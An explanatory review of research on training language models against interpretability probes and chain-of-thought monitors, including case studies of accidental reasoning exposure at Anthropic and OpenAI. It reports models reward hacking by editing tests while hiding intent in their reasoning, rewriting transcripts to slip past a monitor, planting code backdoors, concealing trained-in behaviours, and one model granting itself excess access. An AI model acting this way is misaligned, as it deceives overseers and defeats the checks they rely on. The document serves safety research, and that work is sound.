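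Later training can also make a problem harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three defences against emergent misalignment: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Models often gave no misaligned answers on standard evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the bad training data. The defences still reduced misbehaviour when those cues were present. The paper did not test the four methods in this section, but preventative steering works much like inoculation prompting, so its low misalignment scores may also hide misbehaviour that such cues would trigger.

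### Whether the original vector still works

None of the four methods rewards the model for fooling a detector, but they can still put pressure on one. Fel and colleagues show that as a penalty on the activation along v grows, its effect approaches the constraint imposed by removing v. When a linear function reads the result, training also follows the same path. CAFT can therefore cause the same problem as a probe penalty. If the model needs the concept to fit the data, training rebuilds it in directions other than v, and a probe along v then gives a falsely reassuring score. If the narrow lesson is enough to fit the data, training doesn't push the concept into other directions, and the probe should remain mostly useful.

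Preventative steering can mislead a probe in a different way. The layers before the edit may learn to subtract the vector that the developer adds after them, and they would keep subtracting it once she stops adding it. In the earlier coding example, the probe's direction was (2, −1), and a typical hardcoded solution had activations of (3, 1) and a score of 2.5. If the developer adds half of (2, −1) during training and the earlier layers learn to cancel it completely, the same solution later has activations of (2, 1.5) and a score of 0, right on the threshold, even if the model still hardcodes just as often. Such a shift would be most misleading when behaviour barely changes, and Tang and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even under heavy steering. They scored the models' answers. Repeating the same runs with a probe on the activations would show whether the shift occurs.

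Gradient routing puts the least pressure on a detector, because training does not reward the model for moving the concept out of its assigned place. Until the developer deletes that place, she can use its activity as a monitor, as Cloud and colleagues suggest. They also checked for leaks in a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits. They sent the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the network's internal code and 5 to 9 to the other, then trained a separate decoder on the second half without letting it influence the network. The decoder could not reconstruct 0 to 4, suggesting that the second half did not contain the information needed to do so.

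With patterning, the pressure depends on how often the developer measures. Wang and Murfet measured networks that had finished training, and chose the training data once. They tested the new networks on strings left out of the training data, but they had used the same kind of string to tell which rule the measured networks followed. They plan a version that adjusts the data throughout training, which would be closer to the closed loop Goodfire wants, but each adjustment would also select for a network that looks right on the measure.

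## Can one set of tools train and another test?

The most common proposed solution to the train/test problem is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. McGrath explored this idea in his essay for Goodfire. He thought there were many other possible solutions, and said any of them would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run.

### McGrath's division

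McGrath divides the tools by how much compute they need. A tool used in training must need little per example because it has to run on a huge number of them, while a thorough test can be slow and use a lot of compute because it has to run only once, before release.

| Stage | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features |
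| Training | Transcoder | Predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few learned features |
| Training | Parameter decomposition | Splits the weights into parts that each do a piece of the computation |
| Testing | Activation oracle | A language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations |
| Testing | LatentQA | A closely related method of asking questions about activations |
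| Testing | Interpretability agent | A language model that plans and runs its own investigation with tools like these |

Most of his optimism about the plan comes from how capable he expects interpretability agents to become.

McGrath also points out that the main weakness of this approach is that the most successful tools so far, SAEs and their relatives, all rely on the assumption that, roughly, a model gives each concept its own direction in the activations and uses only a few of these directions at a time. If training moved a concept into a form that doesn't fit this assumption, all of these tools could miss it. McGrath therefore has more hope for activation oracles, which can learn to read a wider range of patterns. But he accepts that if every tool has to rely on some common principle, the tools can only differ so much.

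The flexibility of oracles also has drawbacks. *Activation Oracles* (2025) lists unreliable answers and poor calibration among the method's limitations, and says simpler approaches may do as well on some common tasks. An oracle that fails can also give a fluent, plausible explanation, where a failed probe would give only a wrong number.

### Why shared misses matter

Suppose a coding model makes 100 hardcoded attempts, and two tools each catch 90 of them. Training against the first tool removes the 90 it catches and leaves ten. If the tools' misses are unrelated, the second tool catches nine of those ten. If the tools tend to miss the same attempts, it catches fewer, perhaps only four.

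In the second case, training has not changed the tool, but its success rate has fallen from 90% to 40% because the attempts that remain are the ones it was always bad at. A developer who checked the tool on ordinary hardcoded attempts would still measure 90%.

Training against the first tool can also change the model's activations in a way that makes the second tool less accurate. In the earlier arithmetic with two tests, this inaccuracy was the share of misaligned models that slipped past the held-out test. A developer needs to know the combined effect, which is how often the second tool catches the misbehaviour that *remains* after training against the first.

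Having many tools doesn't guarantee several independent tests, because two tools can miss the same things for ordinary reasons. Probes fitted to the same labelled attempts will tend to repeat any mistakes in the labels, and linear probes at different layers may all miss the same nonlinear pattern.

### Fitting a new probe afterwards

The smallest change of tool is to train against one probe, then fit a new probe of the same type to the finished model. This has worked fairly well so far.

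*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* started with models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them using a probe for harmful content. When the probe stayed frozen, the models mostly kept producing harmful text and shifted their activations across the probe's fixed boundary. But a linear function could still separate harmful from harmless text.

In the earlier two-activation example, hardcoded attempts scored 2.5 on average and honest ones −2.5. If training shifts every pair of activations by (−2, 1), every score falls by 5, so the averages become −2.5 and −7.5. The probe no longer flags anything, but the two groups are still 5 points apart, so the developer can restore the original scores just by adding 5 to the probe's constant.

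*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* found a similar result with Google's small Gemma-3-1B model. Retraining the probes afterwards often restored about the same accuracy, so a diverse set of probes was mostly unnecessary. Surprisingly, training with probes through DPO also preserved the probes' accuracy better than training with a classifier that read only the text, so it isn't safe to assume that training on outputs leaves the internals unchanged.

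Probes can lose accuracy in ordinary training too. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that during reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the drop. Any study of training against a probe needs this kind of comparison, because some of the changes it finds may have happened anyway.

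### Refreshing the probe during training

Developers could also refit the probe while training continues, which worries Neel Nanda more than training against a frozen probe. A refitted probe tracks information that has moved, so the model would have to either change its behaviour or make the information unreadable to any probe of that type. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective, but fears that the model will stop being easy to probe.

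A commenter replied that training against a probe is no riskier the second time. It can have three results: the behaviour improves, the information moves but a new probe can find it, or the information moves and no new probe works. Nanda seems willing to risk the third result once. If the second result occurs, the commenter sees no reason to think the third has become more likely, because a model that moved the information in a simple way before will probably do so again.

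Nanda answered that repeated refreshing applies much more pressure and will eventually break the ability to probe. Both could be right. If each refresh has the same 1% chance of leading to the third result, the chance of that happening at least once in 100 refreshes is about 63%. If the chance per refresh is 0.01%, it is only about 1%. So the disagreement depends on how large the risk per refresh is and whether it stays constant.

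*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this directly. Its setup is similar to the harmfulness paper's above, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. After each update to the model, the probes were trained for a few more steps on labelled examples and the model's new activations. Gradients passed through the probes, which is usually considered the riskiest way to use probes in training.

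The frozen probes quickly stopped helping, while the updated ones greatly reduced harmful answers and preserved the model's general abilities. The updated probes also outperformed DPO on a comparable amount of data. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one trained model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, although nobody chose this strange way of avoiding harm. In a second experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became less likely to contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

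In both experiments, a new probe fitted after training was about as accurate as one fitted to the original model. This is good evidence that refreshing a probe doesn't always destroy it. It is weaker evidence about long training runs, because nothing in these experiments rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The probes supplied the only signal about harmfulness or honesty, and the penalty for a token disappeared once its score was low enough, so the pressure mostly stops once a model has learned to write harmless text.

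In reinforcement learning on code, the pressure to hardcode could continue for the whole run. A LessWrong post whose title begins *training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* argues that the danger depends on how well a model can disguise a feature without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training rewards having that feature. Harmfulness was a favourable case on both counts, because a model needs to represent harmful content to understand much of what it reads, and the training didn't reward producing it.

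Refreshing may still leave a model less readable than it could have been, since Fel and colleagues found the model trained with a frozen copy easier to monitor.

### Tools of a different kind

A new linear probe is very similar to the old one. McGrath's plan depends on larger differences between tools, which researchers have measured much less. *RL-Obfuscation* found that when a model learns to evade one type of probe, some other types fail too, while others still work.

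Nanda suggests that if probing for one concept stops working, probes for other concepts may still work. That seems likely when the concepts are unrelated, but less likely for related ones such as reward hacking and deception, and there are few experiments on this.

SAEs and probes do seem to use partly different information. An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, so a linear probe's score splits the same way:

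score = w·reconstruction + w·error + b

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined this with a reward-hacking probe from FAR.AI's work. Removing the SAE features that mattered most to the probe reversed about a third of its classifications when it was applied only to the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the original activations. The probe could rely on information that those features did not contain.

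This is mildly encouraging for training with one tool and testing with another. If developers trained a model using SAE features, a probe might still catch something the SAE leaves out. But the experiment didn't involve training a model against either tool.

Developers can repair a linear probe by refitting it to a changed model with correct labels. But if they update an activation oracle on a model that hides something, and the training data doesn't identify what is hidden, the oracle may learn to ignore it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that had been trained to hide a particular concept, as in the word game Taboo. The oracles often became worse at identifying the hidden concept, though many could still identify other concepts in other models.

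*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of several tools on the same model. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a conversation is a test. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are being tested, but a model that stops mentioning it may still recognise tests. To study silent recognition, the team needed a label for it.

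Qwen3.5-27B was trained on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to leave the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning, but to keep the sign in its answers. The sign was meant to show when the model had recognised a test without saying so.

The team tried ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely later. They built all the tools on the original model, so none was trained on the sign's meaning. None consistently predicted the sign better than chance.

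The tool that takes little compute and the one that takes much more therefore failed on the same problem, as a developer who trains with one kind and tests with the other would fear. But both may have been poor at this task before training, so their failure on the trained model doesn't by itself show that training broke them. The sign may also be an imperfect label for the idea of being evaluated. When the prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz, but in only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in safety testing. Yet the original model had remarked in 14% of its HarmBench answers that the request looked like an evaluation. The sign may partly mark questions that look like exam questions, which a tool built to find the idea of being evaluated could miss.

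The division of tools that McGrath proposed is still untested. None of these studies trained a model with SAEs, transcoders or parameter decomposition and then tested it with oracles or agents.

### An experiment across methods

In an April 2026 LessWrong discussion of whether to train against monitors, a commenter proposed an experiment to measure correlated failure. Researchers would take several methods of finding misbehaviour and a set of models with planted bad behaviours, then train the models against one method. They would measure how much less often the models misbehave, and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

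Repeating this for every method would give a table with training tools as rows and testing tools as columns. A developer could then choose a pair in which training on the first tool does little damage to the second. The table need not be symmetrical. For example, training against a probe might leave oracles intact, while training against an oracle might break every probe.

The experiment is difficult because successful training leaves few cases of misbehaviour on which to test the second tool. If the misbehaviour falls from 50% to 2% of answers, 1,000 answers contain only 20 cases. If the second tool's true success rate on such cases is 80%, an estimate from 20 cases could easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 12,000 answers. Researchers would also need a version of each model that went through the same training without a detector,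 to separate the detector's effect from changes the training would cause anyway.

No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that would also suit the proposed experiment. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or hardcoding test cases. The team trained these behaviours into the models using either invented documents about the model or example conversations, then trained the models not to admit their behaviour when questioned.

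This second step resembles training against one auditing method, which is asking the model about its behaviour. The weaker version taught the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stronger version, which used a method called KTO, also penalised answers that did reveal it. An investigator agent then tried to identify each behaviour, either through conversation alone or with an extra tool. The table shows the average change in its success rate when it had one of five tools that read or edit the model's activations.

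| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Training that acted only on the model's text was therefore associated with a drop in the usefulness of tools that use its internals. If this generalises, keeping interpretability tools out of training does not fully protect them, and training only on text while reserving internals for testing could still make those tests less reliable.

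Still, these figures measure how useful a tool is to an agent, not how much information the tool can extract. A tool that does nothing should leave the success rate unchanged, but these tools lowered it, probably because they distracted the agent. One of the five also used a direction computed from prompts that lead models to confess, so training against confession may have weakened that tool directly.

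Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because of the traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 paper, reports that success at finding a planted quirk depends strongly on the training method used to plant it. A table based on one kind of planted behaviour could therefore give developers false confidence about behaviour that arises by accident.

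### What interpretability adds to audits today

Nanda doubts that developers have much of a test to protect yet. In February 2026, he pointed out that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. He considered its use there experimental and thought no important conclusion depended on it.

Auditing games, in which investigators look for a problem that researchers have planted in a model, provide some evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one in which three of four human teams discovered a reward-hacking objective that the model's developers had trained it to conceal. In another game, investigators who could only converse with the models couldn't identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

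Their own results with the investigator agent are less favourable to interpretability. Through ordinary conversation, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit overall, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have.

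The internal tools did help in some cases. On a model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the bias in 15 attempts with each of two tools that had no access to internals. On a model that hardcoded test cases, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

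This gap between finding a clue and using it matters for McGrath's plan, which relies heavily on future agents. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, and a more capable agent might have followed up the clue. But better agents would also get more out of conversation, so the internal tools won't necessarily become more valuable by comparison.

Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A linear probe detected when the behaviour was active with a score above 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5, even though its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It is an open question how well this would work on a model that was not deliberately trained to misbehave.

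The clearest case of an internal tool contributing to a real audit involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that the model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, which made the results hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model act less as if someone was testing it, so the tests became informative again.

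Silent recognition has since become a larger problem. According to Donnelly and colleagues, system cards usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the reasoning text for mentions of it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, it identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5%. Someone reading only the reasoning text would have concluded that awareness had fallen. Interpretability would be very useful here if it worked reliably, but it did not in the team's own experiment.

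Probes are also useful against misuse, as Nanda acknowledged. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs worked poorly in real conditions, especially when the input was much longer than the examples used to fit the probe, and they proposed designs that handle this better. These probes detect what a user is trying to do, so they would be valuable even if no tool could read a model's motives. Training a model against a probe for harmful content could make these probes less reliable.

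Nanda's low estimate therefore still fits the search for hidden goals, where internal tools help only sometimes and other methods often do better. It fits less well for misuse and for tests that a model recognises as tests, where the tools that have worked are mostly probes and simple differences between activations. In the same talk, Nanda said that SAEs were quite good for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but that probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

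This suggests a problem with dividing the tools by how much compute they need. The tools that need little, which a developer would most like to use in training, include the ones with the best record in audits, and oracles and agents have not yet been shown to be adequate replacements. SAEs, which McGrath assigns to training, may be more useful for exploring a finished model. A developer could instead reserve whole properties for testing. For example, she might train against probes for false claims but never train on evaluation awareness with any tool, so that she could still remove it when testing the model. The proposed experiment could measure whether the second property would remain readable.

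## Would the conditions hold in a frontier training run?

Most of the proposed conditions require a developer to keep something out of training, such as a second test or a whole property like evaluation awareness. This is fairly easy for a small team running one experiment, but harder in a frontier run, which involves many teams, a huge number of training tasks and data from earlier models. AI companies have already tried to keep the chain of thought out of training in such runs, and their record is the best available guide to how well they would protect a probe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the chance to monitor this text new and fragile.

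### Training against a reasoning monitor

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how useful the reasoning text is. During a frontier run at OpenAI, they had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for reward hacking in coding tasks. The model in training had found two hacks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the unit tests ran, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the team could count the instances GPT-4o missed.

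GPT-4o detected 95% of these hacks when given both the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when given the actions alone. It also flagged the second hack before the researchers noticed it, and they repaired the tasks that allowed it.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a less capable model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they reversed the model's edits. This time the monitor, GPT-4o, saw only the reasoning. With an ordinary reward, the model cheated increasingly often, but the cheating was explicit in its reasoning, and halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case.

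The team then rewarded only solutions that passed the tests without triggering the monitor. The new model solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first one, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Typically, the model discussed several sensible fixes in its reasoning, then edited a test so that it would always pass. As in Wong and colleagues' experiments with probes, training improved the behaviour but made the detector less effective.

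Baker and colleagues compared training against the monitor with leaving it out of training and using it only to reject finished solutions, with up to 32 tries per problem. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions with no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the rate of cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the rate for the model trained without the monitor stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the model trained without the monitor often failed to produce any solution that the monitor would accept.

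A developer who could see the turning point could stop there and keep the benefit. The team saw it only because they had built tasks in which they could count cheating without the monitor. They suggest that companies may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to leave its reasoning alone, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

### What the monitor could see

Josh Levy objected that the experiment made hiding unusually easy. The monitor could not see the model's actions, so the model could edit the tests openly and had to disguise only its reasoning. If the monitor had seen both, solving the problem might have been easier than hiding the hack in both. Baker and colleagues similarly say that hacks this simple could succeed only because the monitor did not see the actions, which they withheld to study the effect on reasoning alone.

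*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that supports Levy. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors (hidden security flaws) into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor read only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped it insert backdoors without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

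So a more complete monitor makes evasion harder but doesn't remove the problem. In OpenAI's frontier run, the monitor with access to everything still missed 5% of the instances of two very simple hacks, before any training against it. By the earlier calculation, missed hacks would outnumber honest solutions on any problem the model solves honestly in less than about 5% of attempts.

What the developer rewards also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning. They predict that monitorability will fall if the two parts conflict, stay the same if they are unrelated ("orthogonal"), and improve if they are aligned. When they trained language models to test this, conflicting rewards reduced monitorability and were difficult to optimise.

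The coding model illustrates the three cases. If hardcoding passes the tests, a penalty for mentioning the test file conflicts with the reward for passing, because the model hardcodes best when it can think about that file. A penalty for bad spelling in the reasoning is mostly unrelated to passing the tests. A reward for planning a general solution is aligned with the tests if only general solutions pass them.

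Kaufmann and colleagues studied text, so applying their framework to activations is a guess. If it carries over, it predicts trouble exactly when a developer would most want a probe penalty, because a penalty on reward hacking conflicts with the task reward whenever a hack works.

### Indirect pressure on reasoning

A company can also change a model's reasoning without scoring it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. For example, if a developer penalises answers that admit to copying from the test file, the model may stop admitting it in its reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this effect among the ways to lose monitorability, citing Drori and colleagues, and adds badly specified rewards as another.

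Even a safeguard such as a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for departing from the original model's text, may have this effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway. In a run without a KL penalty, the model's reasoning matched what it did, but in a run with one, it didn't. One possible reason is that the original model, if it had just been asked not to cheat, would rarely say that it was going to, so the penalty discourages the trained model from saying so.

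This comparison covers only two runs, so it is weak evidence. A strong KL penalty was one of the safeguards that worked best in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors, and the July 2026 review of Goodfire's methods also recommends one. But a developer who used one to protect her probes might make the chain of thought less reliable.

Companies also fine-tune new models on text from older ones. If an older model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a newer one trained on its transcripts may learn to do the same, even if nobody scores the newer model's reasoning.

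### Anthropic's accidental exposures

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the practice had failed because a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

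The error affected office work, a small set of science and engineering tasks, and tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. In some cases, the code with access to the reasoning included preference models, which score a response by how good people would find it. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

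Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, most of them near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because its staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid this.

Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, thinks the current harm is small. It criticizes Anthropic for finding the first technical error in Opus 4.6 but not changing its process enough to prevent or find the second. It speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It expects such errors to become more common as companies hand more of the work to AI systems.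 It concedes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not depend much on reading the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

The 8% figure is weak evidence of how much damage the error did. Under Kaufmann and colleagues' framework, the damage would depend on whether the reasoning affected the reward code's output, and whether that effect conflicted with the rest of the reward. If the reasoning had no effect on the output, the error would do no harm. It could do harm if a preference model gave lower scores to admissions of cutting corners, in a task where cutting corners earns more reward. A commenter wondered whether the model's reasoning is more controllable on software engineering tasks, which the error did not affect, than on the tasks it did affect.

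Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI announced that it had made the same mistake, after Redwood Research's post had praised the company for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI had a policy against directly grading the chain of thought, but using a new automated system, it found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and for two smaller models. The newer GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

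OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to this review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI offered two main kinds of evidence that this did little harm:

- Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without it agreed when their prompts differed slightly.
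- OpenAI's monitorability score stayed roughly constant over the affected part of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score did not change, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models, but gives an example of what the evidence could still miss. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gave only those a worse score, the model would learn not to mention the goal. The two kinds of grader would still agree almost all the time, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The review puts the chance that training suppressed statements like this at about 3%.

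Whether such a small pressure could have any effect depends on the length of the run, which OpenAI keeps secret. The review's guess is ten trillion tokens. In its example, the grader's reaction would then affect 0.1% of 1.5% of them, or 150 million tokens. (The review multiplies the percentages incorrectly and gets a share ten times too large.) Those 150 million tokens equal about 7% of all the tokens in Goodfire's experiment on false claims, and they would all push on one rare kind of statement.

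OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than the accidents had, and the reasoning did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but points out that a model might stop mentioning a rare bad motive much sooner than it would change its general tone.

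### Finding an exposure

Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed Anthropic's 8% error. The table shows the calculation, which assumes that the reviewer samples evenly from the whole run and knows what to look for.

| Model | Share of training exposed | Chance that 100 samples include an exposed one | Samples for a 95% chance |
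|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Nobody would read 30,000 samples by hand, but a program could run a better check. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample and seeing whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the error in the earlier Claude models should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for checking tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

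A developer could test a held-out probe the same way, by changing its stored scores and checking whether any reward changed. Activations are also harder to expose to reward code by accident, because that code normally receives text and would have to run the model again to get them. Accidental exposure becomes more likely if a company stores probe scores next to its transcripts, as it might if it used probes to monitor training.

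However, this test detects only direct exposure, not a probe's influence on the choice of training data or the indirect effects of training on outputs.

### What developers say about activations

Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview seems to be the clearest public statement of how a frontier developer handles internals. Anthropic says it does not train against any monitoring of chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions: the technical error, and its use of tools that could read the reasoning to filter some fine-tuning data that was based on earlier models' transcripts. Both exceptions concern text, so by this account Anthropic did not use probe scores to train Mythos Preview.

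The statement describes what Anthropic did and doesn't commit it to doing the same with later models. It would rule out a probe penalty, but it is less clear whether it would rule out preventative steering or concept ablation, which change activations without using a monitor. Anthropic does use inoculation prompting, McGrath's favourite example of not fighting backprop, as a backup against reward hacks that teach a model to misbehave more widely. The policy in OpenAI's disclosure covers only the chain of thought.

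Anthropic also describes how it keeps its tests separate from training while still acting on the results. It never trains against its outer layer of checks (monitoring during training, audits and monitoring after release). When one of these checks reveals a problem, the team builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Anthropic says it took several months to fix blackmail by models acting as agents, and that it has chosen not to fix some other behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't studied their causes enough.

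One of these fixes shows how a developer could reduce the incentive to evade a detector. In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that tempt the model to do this, and penalised it when it did. The tasks give no reward for completing the work, so a model that misbehaves covertly gains nothing. A developer could use a probe in the same way, applying a penalty only on tasks where the unwanted behaviour earns no reward. This would resemble the experiments with harmful text in which refitted probes stayed accurate.

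Anthropic's tests of its own monitor suggest that the separation matters a great deal. The monitor, which reads transcripts of training episodes, reliably detected about 90% of a set of known reward hacks. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make the monitor less likely to notice them. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for the hack to count as a severe problem. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

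Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically hard because the company does not train against the monitor. If it did, the test would be fairly mild compared with what the monitor would face, since reinforcement learning allows far more than 50 attempts. However, the model would see only a score, not the monitor's reasoning. The monitor also missed one hack because an inoculation prompt had described the hack as allowed. An intervention meant to improve what a model learns can therefore unintentionally weaken a monitor.

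### The engineering cost

Nanda conceded that a simple probe reward would be only fairly annoying to add to a frontier company's training software, but he still expects the second pass through the model to add significant computation. He also says that companies are rational to resist extra complexity because a failed run is expensive. The person who estimated that adding the reward would take a few days replied that the probe itself needs hardly any memory or computation and is unlikely to interfere with anything else.

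Nanda and his critic also disagree about refitting the probe during a run. Nanda considers this very awkward because it puts an unusual operation in the middle of training, while his critic thinks it is not that bad. Another participant doubts that post-training is so delicate, since companies already combine many kinds of feedback in it.

The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI support the critics on this point. Reward code at both companies read something it wasn't supposed to, and training continued normally. If a company can add a signal to its rewards without noticing, the software is probably not a strong barrier to adding one on purpose. Google DeepMind has also done much of the work needed to run probes on a production model, in Kramár and colleagues' project on cyberattacks.

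Intentional design in McGrath's full sense would change the core of the training process, because it involves reading the gradient of every example, labelling its parts and choosing an intervention. McGrath also expects the best techniques to require major changes. The engineering work therefore delays the ambitious methods, but any company that wants to use the simplest one can do so.

Participants disagree about whether the simplest method is also the safest. Nanda worries about it less because no gradient passes through the probe. Another participant guesses that it is worse, because a model that learns by trial and error to avoid one probe may learn a behavior that defeats other probes too, whereas passing gradients through a probe will mostly break only that probe.

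### Who would buy the method

Habryka's first worry was that Goodfire would sell these methods to the leading AI companies. McGrath answered that they would be terrible customers. There are very few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. At that price, the customer would have a strong reason to build the technology itself, and it could, because the work is close to what it already does. The methods also require changes deep in the training software, so Goodfire could hardly supply them without revealing how they work.

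Habryka was partly reassured, but he thought a frontier company might buy Goodfire, which would remove most of these obstacles. He also thought most of the industry's profit came from training frontier models, and he could not see where else Goodfire, which had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, would make its money. Others suggested that investors might be betting on scientific discoveries made by interpreting specialised models, or on customers who train their own open models. McGrath confirmed that using interpretability in training is only one of several directions for the company and that its profits don't depend on it.

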